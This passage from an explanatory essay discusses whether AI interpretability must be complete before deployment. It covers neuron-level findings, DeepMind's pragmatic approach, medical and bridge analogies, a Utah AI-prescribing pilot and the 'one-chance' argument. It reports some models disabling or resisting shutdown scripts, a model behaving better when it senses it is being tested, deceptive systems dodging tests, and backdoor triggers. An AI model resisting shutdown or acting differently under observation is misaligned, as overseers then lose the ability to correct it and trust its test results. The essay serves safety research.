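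This is stronger evidence than a plausible label, because the explanation has to reproduce the behaviour it describes. But quotation marks are a very simple case, and for a network of a given size, removing more connections makes it less capable. OpenAI calls the approach "a very ambitious bet" and says there is a long way to go before anyone fully understands the complex behaviour of its most powerful models. Success would also mean that people can build networks they understand, but they still might not be able to understand the ones already in use.

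### Amodei's "MRI for AI"

In April 2025, Amodei wrote that recent advances had convinced him interpretability was on the right track. He wants an "MRI for AI", a scan of the most advanced models that would be highly likely to reveal a wide range of problems, such as tendencies to deceive people or seek power, weaknesses that let users get round safeguards, and gaps in ability. Developers would scan a model, train it to fix the problems they found, and scan it again.

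He said Anthropic's goal was that by 2027, "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". His own prediction was more cautious. He would "bet strongly" on interpretability becoming a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems, even in very advanced AI, within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. He worried that this might be too late, because he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

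Both targets fall short of full mechanistic understanding. A doctor can find a tumour on an MRI scan without knowing how every cell in the body works, and a tool that detects most problems will miss some. Amodei's specific commitments in the essay are about diagnosis, though he writes at one point that the scan would "fully reveal" a model's inner workings.

The best reason to seek a complete account of a model is that nothing less could show that something is absent. Researchers who find a circuit for deception have learned something even if they understand little else in the model, but to show that no such circuit exists, they have to know about every circuit.

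### Cammarata's claim that networks are already clean

In October 2026, Cammarata, who had helped start the programme, argued that researchers had been largely mistaken about its main obstacle. In his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he presents as a working hypothesis, he writes that a network's own neurons are readable without a second network to untangle them first. Cammarata had worked with Olah on InceptionV1 at OpenAI and is now at Goodfire, an interpretability startup.

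He thinks superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. In his view, the network's design made its later layers overflow, and the weak tools of the time made the result look worse than it was. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, with ordinary improvements that engineers have since adopted to help deep layers learn. He and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original's last layer, but he counts 99–100% of that layer's neurons in the retrained version as "easily interpretable". He has put the retrained network online for others to browse.

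He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks overlap unrelated features when they have too few neurons to separate them, the small versions should have had more neurons like the cat-and-car one. Instead, he reports, their neurons covered broader categories. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a large one had a separate neuron for each. This is some of his best evidence, because the result could have contradicted him.

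According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, Cammarata now thinks the famous cat-and-car neuron was responding to a V shape that cat faces and cars share. In another famous example, a car feature seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons, and he and Olah thought the network was storing it there for later neurons to read. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination and that, as far as he knows, nobody has published a different circuit in which a feature is stored and read this way.

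He explains most of the remaining mixed neurons by what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron branches out from what it first detected to related things. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and then detected "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Its training history explains these uses, which might seem unrelated to someone who saw only the finished neuron.

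His figures for language models are less certain. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and the two signs can have different functions, so he counts them separately and calls them poles. From preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, often with small offshoots. Around 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

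These percentages depend on human judgement. Cammarata says they change with the threshold for ignoring weak activations and with what counts as "one thing". A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which could count as one job or several. His audit tool had marked some of the neuron's uses as unrelated to the ship, but on closer inspection the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". The connection may well be real, but people who look for a link between two things can usually find one. A better test is whether a description predicts what a neuron will do on text that the person who wrote the description hasn't seen.

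His colleagues ran tests of this kind on another open model. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents experiment on neurons and write short descriptions of them. A separate AI model, given only a description, could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, since "mentions Colorado" would be enough to pick out the right passages for a Colorado neuron. In a harder test, using the descriptions to imitate a neuron's strong activations undid 73% of the repairable damage caused by switching the neuron off. This suggests that the descriptions capture much of what the neurons do but leave out a fair amount. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

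### How other researchers responded

Landymore (2026), in *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised the essay and that a researcher at the company called it a "major moment in scientific history". Others were less impressed. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks the essay is little more than a hunch and makes the underlying problems no easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, whose team explained the modular addition network, found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings.

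A later paper, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), supports the claim about neurons. Shone and Dunlap examined what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron is active for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John". So a neuron that looks polysemantic from its inputs may have a single, sensible effect. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of the sampled cases or fewer.

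Superposition may still occur elsewhere in a model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, agrees that there is probably little of it in the neurons. But she expects something like it in the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer reads from and adds to. She thinks compression is much more necessary there, and that overlapping features everywhere would create too much interference. If she is right, people could understand what each neuron does and still have trouble interpreting the information that passes between neurons.

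The understanding of InceptionV1 may not be settled either. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find curve detectors in the network's early layers that were not apparent from individual neurons, and to split some polysemantic neurons into clearer parts. The essay's main claims are about later layers, so both could be correct. Still, the paper's findings suggest that looking at neurons one at a time can miss something, and *Media Monitor* reports that the essay's author considers it an open question how important combinations of neurons are.

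### Using AI to do the work

The largest model in Google's open Gemma 3 family has about 1.3 million neurons. Even if every neuron is readable, someone who spent ten minutes on each, working eight hours a day for 250 days a year, would need about 111 years to label them all.

AI agents can work in parallel, which is why Cammarata emphasises experiments "at agentic scale". The agents that Tigges and colleagues used could propose, test and revise a description without a person checking each step. This largely answers the part of the argument from size that concerns human labour, and better AI will reduce that labour further. But the finished account will be just as long, and people will still have to read it unless they are content for an AI to understand it for them.

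### From labelled neurons to an understood network

Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% could both be right, because 90% is the share of neurons that have an identifiable job, while 0.01% is the share of a model's workings that anyone can explain.

In the modular addition network, labelling each of the 433 neurons that fit a formula well with its formula would give a list of sines and cosines, but that list alone wouldn't show that the network is adding angles. Nanda and colleagues also had to work out how the neurons' outputs combine. In a language model, neurons are only part of the mechanism, because attention heads determine which earlier words affect the current one.

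Labels can also be misleading. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that many standard methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a brain scan of a dead salmon that seemed to show the fish responding to human emotions because the researchers deliberately left out a routine statistical correction. A label might also be accurate for ordinary text but not for other inputs. testingthewaters would like to see Goodfire's descriptions tested on gibberish, on prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, and on patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. In this view, a good explanation should help people predict the model's behaviour more accurately than they could by reading the prompt.

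Producing even one word also involves many neurons. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models, keeping only the most active neurons for each word or word fragment and setting the rest to zero. To keep the error from rising more than 2.9%, larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest, while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%.

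A better way of choosing which neurons to keep might reduce that number, but nobody can follow 286,000 labelled parts at once. Engineers face the same problem with the instructions in a large program, and they solve it by grouping instructions into routines and routines into larger units, until a few names cover the whole program. Fully understanding a language model would require a similar hierarchy, and researchers have so far found only pieces of one.

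## The case that partial understanding is enough to deploy AI

In December 2025, Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it had given up trying to completely reverse engineer models and had adopted what it calls a pragmatic approach. The team still studies what happens inside models, but it now chooses problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe and uses whatever method works. Its researchers don't think safety requires anything close to a complete account of how a model works. In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team also shifted its focus from fully explaining neural networks towards safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months.

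### Why the DeepMind team changed course

The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, hoping they would make any set of activations readable. It measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder rebuilt the activations from a given number of active features. The scores improved, but nobody knew how much the improvement mattered. A perfect reconstruction would have been very useful but was never likely, and a slightly smaller error didn't clearly let anyone do anything new.

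The researchers learned more when they used the autoencoders for a practical task. They had predicted that a classifier built from readable features would do better on unfamiliar data, but it mostly didn't. Autoencoders were good at finding things nobody was looking for, such as a goal that other researchers had deliberately hidden in a model. When the team already knew what it wanted to study, simpler methods usually worked better.

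The team's impression is that a network has some readable structure, which accounts for the main features of its behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect its performance. Nearly all the successes so far have come from the readable part. The team is willing to leave the rest unexplained, or to look for ways to limit its effects. This is a gamble, given Hendrycks and Hiscott's worry that summaries leave out special cases, where the risks often are.

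Each project now has a distant goal, such as finding out whether an AI is secretly working against its users, and a "proxy task", which is a measurable task researchers can attempt on today's models. A proxy task is good if success at it would convince the team that it had come closer to the goal. A lie detector that only catches models writing "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a badly chosen proxy task and still miss every model that lies without writing down its intention.

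One of the team's own investigations shows how little understanding can be enough. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was working through maths problems on a computer. It was told that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown before it had finished them all. The model could disable the shutdown script, and it sometimes did, even when told to allow the shutdown.

The researchers read the model's chain of thought, which suggested that it was confused because it could not both finish the problems and accept the shutdown, though its behavior had looked like self-preservation. They then added an instruction that the shutdown took priority over everything else, and the model complied every time.

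The researchers didn't examine any activations, but their explanation led to a prediction that could have failed. The explanation had limits, though. Palisade, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction.

Examining a model's internals is sometimes necessary, but Anthropic's researchers didn't need a complete account of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suppress a pattern of activations that tracked whether it was being tested. When they did, its rate of misbehaviour in safety tests rose from 0% to about 8%.

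### Two objections to the pragmatic approach

In response to the announcement, one safety researcher said that people rarely make important discoveries by planning for them. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories of mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had developed them. They might never have found these theories if they had only considered work they expected to be useful within ten years.

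The DeepMind team accepts that this might be right and wants part of the field to keep doing open-ended research. But it thinks too many interpretability researchers already prefer such work, and that they can easily spend months on something fascinating that leads nowhere. It suggests a time limit, often about two weeks, after which researchers should try to show that their findings help with some measurable task. If the findings don't help, researchers can still continue, but the team thinks they should decide to do so deliberately.

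Newton and Darwin show that curiosity can lead to major discoveries, but not how often it does, because we rarely hear about curious people who found nothing. The objection is also mainly about how to divide research effort. A company deciding whether to release a model this month has to rely on current understanding, unless the lack of a theory is itself a reason to wait.

Another critic, writing in 2026, calls the pragmatic approach a trap. People can judge interpretability research by whether it teaches them something true about a model, or by whether it improves a number, such as how often a monitor catches deception. The critic expects them to judge by the number because it is easier to read. Studying a model's internals takes more work than studying only its outputs, and researchers who do it have to compete with those who don't. The critic therefore expects research on internals to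 survive only if it beats the simpler methods, whether or not anyone learns anything from it.

The critic's example is a tool that uses one language model to put another's activations into words. Its developers acknowledge that nobody can tell which part of the activations led to a given description, and that the tool could describe things that aren't there.

The DeepMind team's partial answer is that the measurable task can be a test of understanding. Researchers can predict the effect of a change, as they did with Gemini, and check whether they were right. This doesn't justify relying on the tool that puts activations into words. People rely on that tool because its descriptions have usually been useful, not because they know how it produces them. Whether that is good enough depends on whether a track record can replace an explanation.

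### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

Doctors often rely on treatments that nobody can explain. The philosopher Alex John London pointed out in 2019 that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century and are still uncertain why it works.

London also argues that trusting explanations too much has hurt patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations for breast cancer because, in theory, removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed the theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because more people in that group were getting cancer and dying.

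London contrasts medicine with structural engineering. Engineers know most of what determines whether a bridge will stand, so their explanations are worth a great deal. In medicine, where knowledge of causes is patchy, he thinks careful testing matters more. Insisting on a simpler but less accurate system means that some patients get an avoidable wrong diagnosis. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless some other benefit makes up for that harm.

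A well-known case seems to count against deploying AI that is only partly understood. A neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die gave people with asthma a lower risk than other patients. The prediction was accurate because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. But a hospital that used the predictions to decide who needed intensive care might have turned those patients away. The researchers preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct.

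London replies that the network correctly predicted what its data allowed it to predict, which was who would probably die given the usual care. He thinks hospitals should use it only for that purpose. This is a fair point, but somebody had to notice the asthma pattern to realise what the network was predicting. Some insight into a model makes such patterns easier to notice, so the case supports partial understanding over none.

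London wants regulators to limit each system to the tasks it has been tested on, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. He doesn't think a good score is enough reason to trust a system, so he also wants developers to test it on data from varied settings, compare it with ordinary care in trials that measure patients' health, and keep checking it once it is in use.

Even with those precautions, AI differs from a drug in ways that weaken the analogy. An aspirin tablet contains the same substance as the tablets in the trials, whereas companies often update their models. Some AI systems also behave differently because they are being tested, which a drug can't do.

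### Trusting a reliable process

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, give a more general reason for relying on a record. They defend a version of reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that is usually right, even if the believer can't say how the process works. Most people trust their memory on this basis. Durán and Jongsma think doctors can trust an algorithm in the same way, using evidence from outside the algorithm.

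They also argue that transparency can't replace this kind of evidence. Suppose a hospital has an algorithm that classifies skin cancers, and adds a second program to explain its answers in terms of a mole's size, shape and colour. The doctors now need a reason to believe the second program, which might leave out something important. If they can't see how it works either, they have the same problem with it as they had with the first.

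Explanations need evidence of their own, but that doesn't make them useless. Nanda and colleagues tested their explanation of the modular addition network by replacing neurons with formulas, and they didn't need a further explanation of the test. They did need the network to keep giving the right answers, so even a very good explanation depends partly on a record of how the system performs.

Durán and Jongsma argue that a reliable algorithm can justify a doctor in believing a diagnosis, but they add that the doctor needs more than that to justify acting on it. A 90-year-old might reasonably refuse surgery for a slow-growing cancer, however accurate the diagnosis. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear, including this gap between belief and action. *On the practical,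 ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the medical debate, argues against autonomous black boxes, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

### Whether people are any more transparent

A judge can give reasons for refusing bail, but can't report the mental processes that led to the decision. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics of opaque AI therefore expect more of machines than of people. Human decisions often rest on hunches and first impressions. A loan officer may favour a well-dressed applicant over a scruffy one, then sincerely give another reason.

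Zerilli and colleagues support a right to an explanation of an algorithm's decision. They think the explanation should resemble those people give one another, which usually take a few sentences and mention the factors that mattered most. They object to demands for an account of the system's inner workings, especially in fields where a less accurate system would do harm. In 2018, for example, a House of Lords committee in the UK said regulators should be able to require more transparent AI in some safety-critical areas, even if it was less accurate.

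Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* breaks the argument into two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and the second is that, if so, wanting opaque AI to be more transparent is a mistake. The second premise is doubtful, because people might have more need to look inside a machine even if human minds are just as opaque. Günther and Kasirzadeh's *Algorithmic and human decision making* likewise defends a higher standard for algorithms in two kinds of situation.

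One reason to hold AI systems to a higher standard than people is that people are alike. A hospital can assume a lot about a doctor before reading her references, such as that she will notice if a patient is a small child or if someone has sent her a photograph of a doll. It can't assume this about an AI system just because the system got the same exam results, so those results are weaker evidence about the AI.

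People are also accountable. A doctor can lose her licence for carelessness, which gives her a reason to be careful. Nobody can threaten an algorithm in the same way, although the law can hold the company that runs it responsible. A fault in a widely used model can also affect many more people than one doctor's bad habit.

One advantage a model has over a human judge is that researchers can give the model the same case a thousand times, changing one detail each time. So being unable to explain a model's inner workings isn't enough reason to rule it out, but the model needs a longer and more varied track record than a person does.

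### Utah's acne pilot

On 5 October 2026, the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments. Adults pay $4.99 a month, answer a questionnaire and scan their face with a phone. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system can prescribe only from an approved set of treatments applied to the skin, and it does not cover severe acne.

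Doctors check less as the record grows. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes three stages:

- For the first 100 patients, two doctors independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it.
- For up to 500 patients after that, the system issues prescriptions itself and a doctor reviews every case afterwards.
- From then on, a doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or that the system has passed to a human.

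To reach the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with doctors, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. These targets all concern results, and none requires anyone to explain how the model reaches its decisions.

The state has dealt with accountability separately. Its agreement with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026), bars the company from using its terms of service to avoid liability for harm that its AI causes. Nolla must also send the state monthly reports, according to *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, by the local broadcaster KSL. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that it remains unclear whether the system also needs federal approval as a medical device.

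Nolla says it tested the system on more than 10,000 cases beforehand and that clinicians agreed with over 96% of its recommendations. An earlier Utah pilot, in which an AI system from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, gives some reason for caution about pre-launch figures. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reported that the system matched doctors more than 99% of the time in the company's data. After five months of the pilot, the reviewing doctors had agreed with 91% of its recommendations to renew, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The sample was small and the two figures may not measure quite the same thing, but 91% would fall short of Nolla's target.

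### How much a clean record proves

Suppose 500 patients go through the second stage without a serious adverse event. The true rate might still be above zero, because a rare event can easily fail to happen in 500 cases. If each patient has the same chance p of a serious event, independently of the others, the chance that n patients all avoid one is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians often set this chance to 5%:

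(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If n patients are treated without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n. That limit is 3% after 100 patients and 0.6% after 500. If the true rate were higher than 0.6%, a run of 500 patients without a failure would happen less than 5% of the time.

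A rate of 0.6% may be reassuring enough for a mild cream, particularly since doctors already know a lot about its side effects, but not for something that could kill people. If 100,000 people used the system, that rate would mean 600 serious events. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the company would need to observe about three million patients without a failure, or 6,000 groups of 500.

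The 95% agreement target is also less precise than it sounds. If doctors agreed with the system in 95 of the first 100 cases, the true rate of agreement could be as low as about 90%. The doctors and the system could also make the same mistake, so agreement doesn't prove that the system is right.

The 3/n rule holds only if someone notices every failure, which is harder when the harm is slow or silent, as when the system classifies a skin cancer as a harmless spot. The trials also have to be independent, so 500 weekly check-ins with the same 50 patients would not count as 500 trials. Finally, the system has to stay the same, and a company update may change it.

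Above all, later cases have to resemble the ones in the trial. Nolla's chief medical advisor told KSL that he hopes to offer the service to patients as young as 13, and he sees promise in using AI to treat urinary tract infections and influenza. Even a perfect record of treating acne in adults would provide little evidence of how well the AI would perform in any of these cases. The formula doesn't account for such changes, and a larger n doesn't correct for them.

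### Where the case is strongest

Partial understanding is most useful for judging whether that last assumption holds. For example, once researchers had found the neurons behind CLIP's mistake about the labelled apple, they could predict similar mistakes about other objects. Similarly, if researchers knew which parts of a face scan the acne system relied on, they could look for patients for whom those parts would be misleading, without needing to understand the rest of the network.

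The DeepMind team also values interpretability as a source of evidence that goes wrong for different reasons than other evidence does. Suppose behavioural tests and a monitor that reads activations each miss one fault in ten. If they miss faults independently, only one fault in a hundred gets past both, but if they miss the same faults, one in ten still does. This is the best argument for combining several imperfect methods, but it works only to the extent that someone has checked how often they fail together.

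The case for deploying a partly understood AI system is stronger when its task is narrow, because later cases are then more likely to resemble earlier ones. It is also stronger when people can reverse the system's errors. Most patients who react badly to an acne cream, for example, can stop using it, and their doctors can learn from what happened. A third favorable condition is that people can check each output without knowing how the system produced it, as they can when a computer verifies a mathematical proof.

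The acne system has a narrow task, its errors are mostly reversible, and a dermatologist can check its prescriptions. General-purpose agents that write software, manage accounts and operate other programs are much harder to justify this way. Their tasks vary too much for any trial to be representative, and some of their mistakes could be permanent. The DeepMind team is ultimately concerned with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. A clean record on earlier tasks would be least informative for such systems.

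## The case that full understanding must come before powerful AI

Some researchers think no record of past performance could justify releasing an AI system far more capable than people. They think developers must understand such a system before letting it act, but disagree about how much understanding that takes.

Yampolskiy sets the strictest condition. In *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette*, he and a co-author argue that people could control a superintelligence only if they could explain its choices, predict them, and verify both the explanations and the predictions. He thinks no one can do this, and he sees this as a reason never to build a superintelligence.

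Other researchers would accept a proof that a system has certain properties, even if much of the system remained unexplained. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to describe the algorithms inside a model well enough to estimate how often it will cause a catastrophe.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, focuses on much smaller systems, such as those that help judges decide who gets bail. She thinks people should make such decisions with models simple enough to read.

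The best-known argument for waiting comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They want AI to become a mature science before anyone builds powerful systems, and they think it is nowhere near mature. They don't insist on a proof or an account of every number in a model.

### The one-chance argument

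Yudkowsky and Soares point out that companies grow AI systems instead of designing them, so nobody directly chooses a system's goals. Training rewards certain behaviour, and many different goals could produce that behaviour. In an interview with the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares compares this with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had many descendants, yet those descendants invented contraception. Similarly, a chatbot that is helpful today might do something quite different once it had more options. Soares expects that an AI that didn't care about people would use the world's resources for its own ends, and that people would die as a side effect, even if the AI didn't hate them.

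In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an essay on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares divide the future at the point where AI becomes able to kill everyone or to resist correction. Developers have to do all their testing before that point, but the results have to hold after it. In their analogy, someone is considering whether to make a colleague, Bob, dictator of the country, and tests him as mock dictator of a town. Bob may behave well because the townspeople can still beat him up, so his good behavior is weak evidence of what he would do with an army.

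The last step in the argument is that nobody could learn from the first serious failure. Early submarines often flooded or exploded, and engineers improved them by studying what went wrong. If a superintelligence killed everyone, no engineers would be left to build a safer one.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't think a large body of successful tests would solve this. Newton's mechanics made excellent predictions for a very long time, and one of the few signs that it was wrong was a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. Yet the theory fails badly near the speed of light. A regulator who had to approve a spacecraft for such speeds should have refused because of that discrepancy, despite all the evidence in Newton's favour.

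Critics doubt that there will be only one chance. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* argues that AI will improve continuously, so people will see many accidents before any system can kill everyone. It also calls the division into before and after "anti empirical", because it would discount any evidence about alignment that researchers could gather today. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a similar complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. A review in Lawfare says the book's thesis depends on three questions it doesn't settle: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system.

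The charge of unfalsifiability is only partly fair. Nobody can safely test what happens once an AI is able to take over, but researchers can test some of the steps that lead there, such as whether models behave differently when their input suggests that nobody is watching. The critics are right that a change of situation doesn't prove that good behaviour will stop, since most machines work outside the factory where they were tested. Yudkowsky and Soares expect failure in this case because an AI able to take over would have an option, and perhaps a motive, that no tested AI had. That is a good reason to distrust the tests, but it doesn't show that the AI would try to take over.

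### Seeing a problem without being able to fix it

Gradual progress would give people warnings, but they would have to know what the warnings meant. In *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of *Titan*, a submersible that took paying passengers to the wreck of the *Titanic*. Its builder, OceanGate, fitted the hull with sensors and told critics that these would reveal any weakness before it became dangerous. In July 2022, passengers heard a loud bang, and the sensors recorded a permanent change in the strain on the hull. Nobody at the company recognised this as an emergency. *Titan* made a few more deep dives without trouble, then imploded in June 2023, killing everyone aboard. OceanGate had the measurements but didn't understand carbon-fibre hulls well enough to know which readings were dangerous.

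Yudkowsky and Soares think interpretability is in a similar state, though they strongly support it. They once urged a large philanthropic foundation to spend a billion dollars on the field if it could find a way to. In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, they guess that interpretability is between 1/50th and 1/5,000th as far along as it needs to be.

The engineers of Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov, could have said exactly what every number in the program meant and roughly what would happen if they changed it. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this very different from knowing only that a number has something to do with a certain topic.

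The essay also describes a success. A small language model kept answering that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Researchers at Transluce, an independent lab, found that some of the model's most active parts were associated with the September 11 attacks, dates and Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the activations for dates and verses, the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration but pointed out that anyone could easily have fixed such a mistake in a five-line program.

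The researchers could fix this error because they knew the right answer and could see at once whether the change had worked. Neither is true of an AI's long-term goals. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that being able to read an AI's mind doesn't mean being able to shape it as one likes. Even a perfect reading of today's model wouldn't show how its thinking might change as it became more capable, or what the successors it built would be like. They therefore treat understanding as necessary but not sufficient.

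Olah is more hopeful. According to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, he thinks interpretability gives developers a "mulligan", or second try. They can inspect a model before deploying it and, if it has learned something dangerous, discard it and train another. The essay adds that this works only while the AI isn't actively deceiving the interpretability tools.

How much it helps to retrain after catching a dangerous model also depends on how often training goes wrong. Suppose the tools catch 90% of dangerous models and never reject a safe one. If half of all training runs produce a dangerous model, then 5% of runs produce a dangerous model that passes and 50% produce a safe one that passes, so about 9% of the models that pass are dangerous. If 99% of runs go wrong, those figures become 9.9% and 1%, and about 91% of the models that pass are dangerous. People who expect most runs to turn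 out well therefore have more reason to value imperfect tools than Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect nearly all runs to go wrong.

### Why a drug trial is a poor comparison

London drew on medicine to argue for relying on tests, but an AI model, unlike aspirin, may be able to recognise that it is being tested. If it behaves well for that reason, its behaviour in the test is no guide to what it will do elsewhere. In an Anthropic experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more often when researchers suppressed its sense of being tested, which suggests that this is already a practical problem.

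A simple model shows how much it matters. Suppose a deceptive system recognises each test with probability r and then behaves well, but misbehaves visibly whenever it fails to recognise one. An honest system always passes. After n clean tests, the odds that the system is deceptive are:

odds after = odds before × rⁿ

If r is 0.99 and the system's successes at spotting tests are independent, 500 clean tests reduce the odds about 150-fold. If r is 1, clean tests don't reduce the odds at all, however many there are. The 500 tests also barely reduce the odds if they all share a single clue, such as an artificial-looking file name, because together they then provide no more evidence than one test. The 3/n rule does not account for either case.

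*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) likewise says that tests cannot easily rule out that a system is detecting and subverting them. It adds that someone could train a model to misbehave in response to a secret trigger, and that cryptographic techniques can make such a trigger very hard to find. Testers miss problems even without sabotage. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

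Bridges seem a better comparison, since engineers do understand them. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. This supports the idea that theory makes things safer. But people kept building bridges while they worked out the theory, and each collapse left survivors who could study it. According to the one-chance argument, AI developers won't have that opportunity to learn from failure.

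Training might also hide a model's faults, a problem that bridges don't tend to have. If developers use their tools to find bad behaviour and then train it away, the faults that remain will tend to be ones the tools can't detect. Wiblin's summary of an interview with Nanda suggests that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help people "muddle through", provided that they also use other methods. On the view that full understanding must come first, the remaining 10% is the main worry, because a dangerous goal would be there. This is a serious concern about deception, but it applies less to ordinary mistakes, since nothing pushes a system that prescribes acne treatment to hide the fact that it misreads dark photographs.

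### Proof instead of testing

Testing a sorting program shows that it worked on the lists tried, while a mathematical proof can show that it will sort every possible list. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that proofs like this are the only guaranteed way to control artificial general intelligence.

Under Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal, developers would still train neural networks, but mainly to discover useful algorithms and knowledge. People, with AI's help, would write a specification of what the finished system must and must not do. AI would then write ordinary code that does what the network learned to do, along with a proof that the code meets the specification. Powerful computer chips would run only code that came with a valid proof. Tegmark and Omohundro expect networks to be too messy to verify easily, so they would use interpretability partly to extract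 a network's knowledge and turn it into code.

Nobody would have to trust the AI that wrote the proof, because proofs are much easier to check than to find. One program that checks proofs across mainstream mathematics is 300 lines long. Finding a proof means searching through an enormous number of possible ones, but breaking the problem into independent parts shrinks the search. A proof that needs 40 yes-or-no choices has 2⁴⁰ possibilities, or about a trillion, but if it splits into two independent halves of 20 choices each, there are only 2 × 2²⁰ to search, or about two million.

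Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a hostile AI might find. This is right in principle, because a computer has a finite number of states. But the shortest proof might be too long for anyone to find, so failing to find one doesn't show that the system is unsafe.

Dalrymple and colleagues, who include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, describe a broader family of methods, each with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification, or at least an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. For a self-driving car, the world model might cover braking distances and pedestrians' movements, and the specification might include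 a rule against hitting anyone.

In this scheme, people need to understand the world model and the specification, but not the AI itself. The paper ranks world models by how much safety they would provide. A trained simulator that nobody can read ranks near the bottom, a model that human experts have fully audited ranks higher, and one that researchers have verified against the laws of physics ranks higher still.

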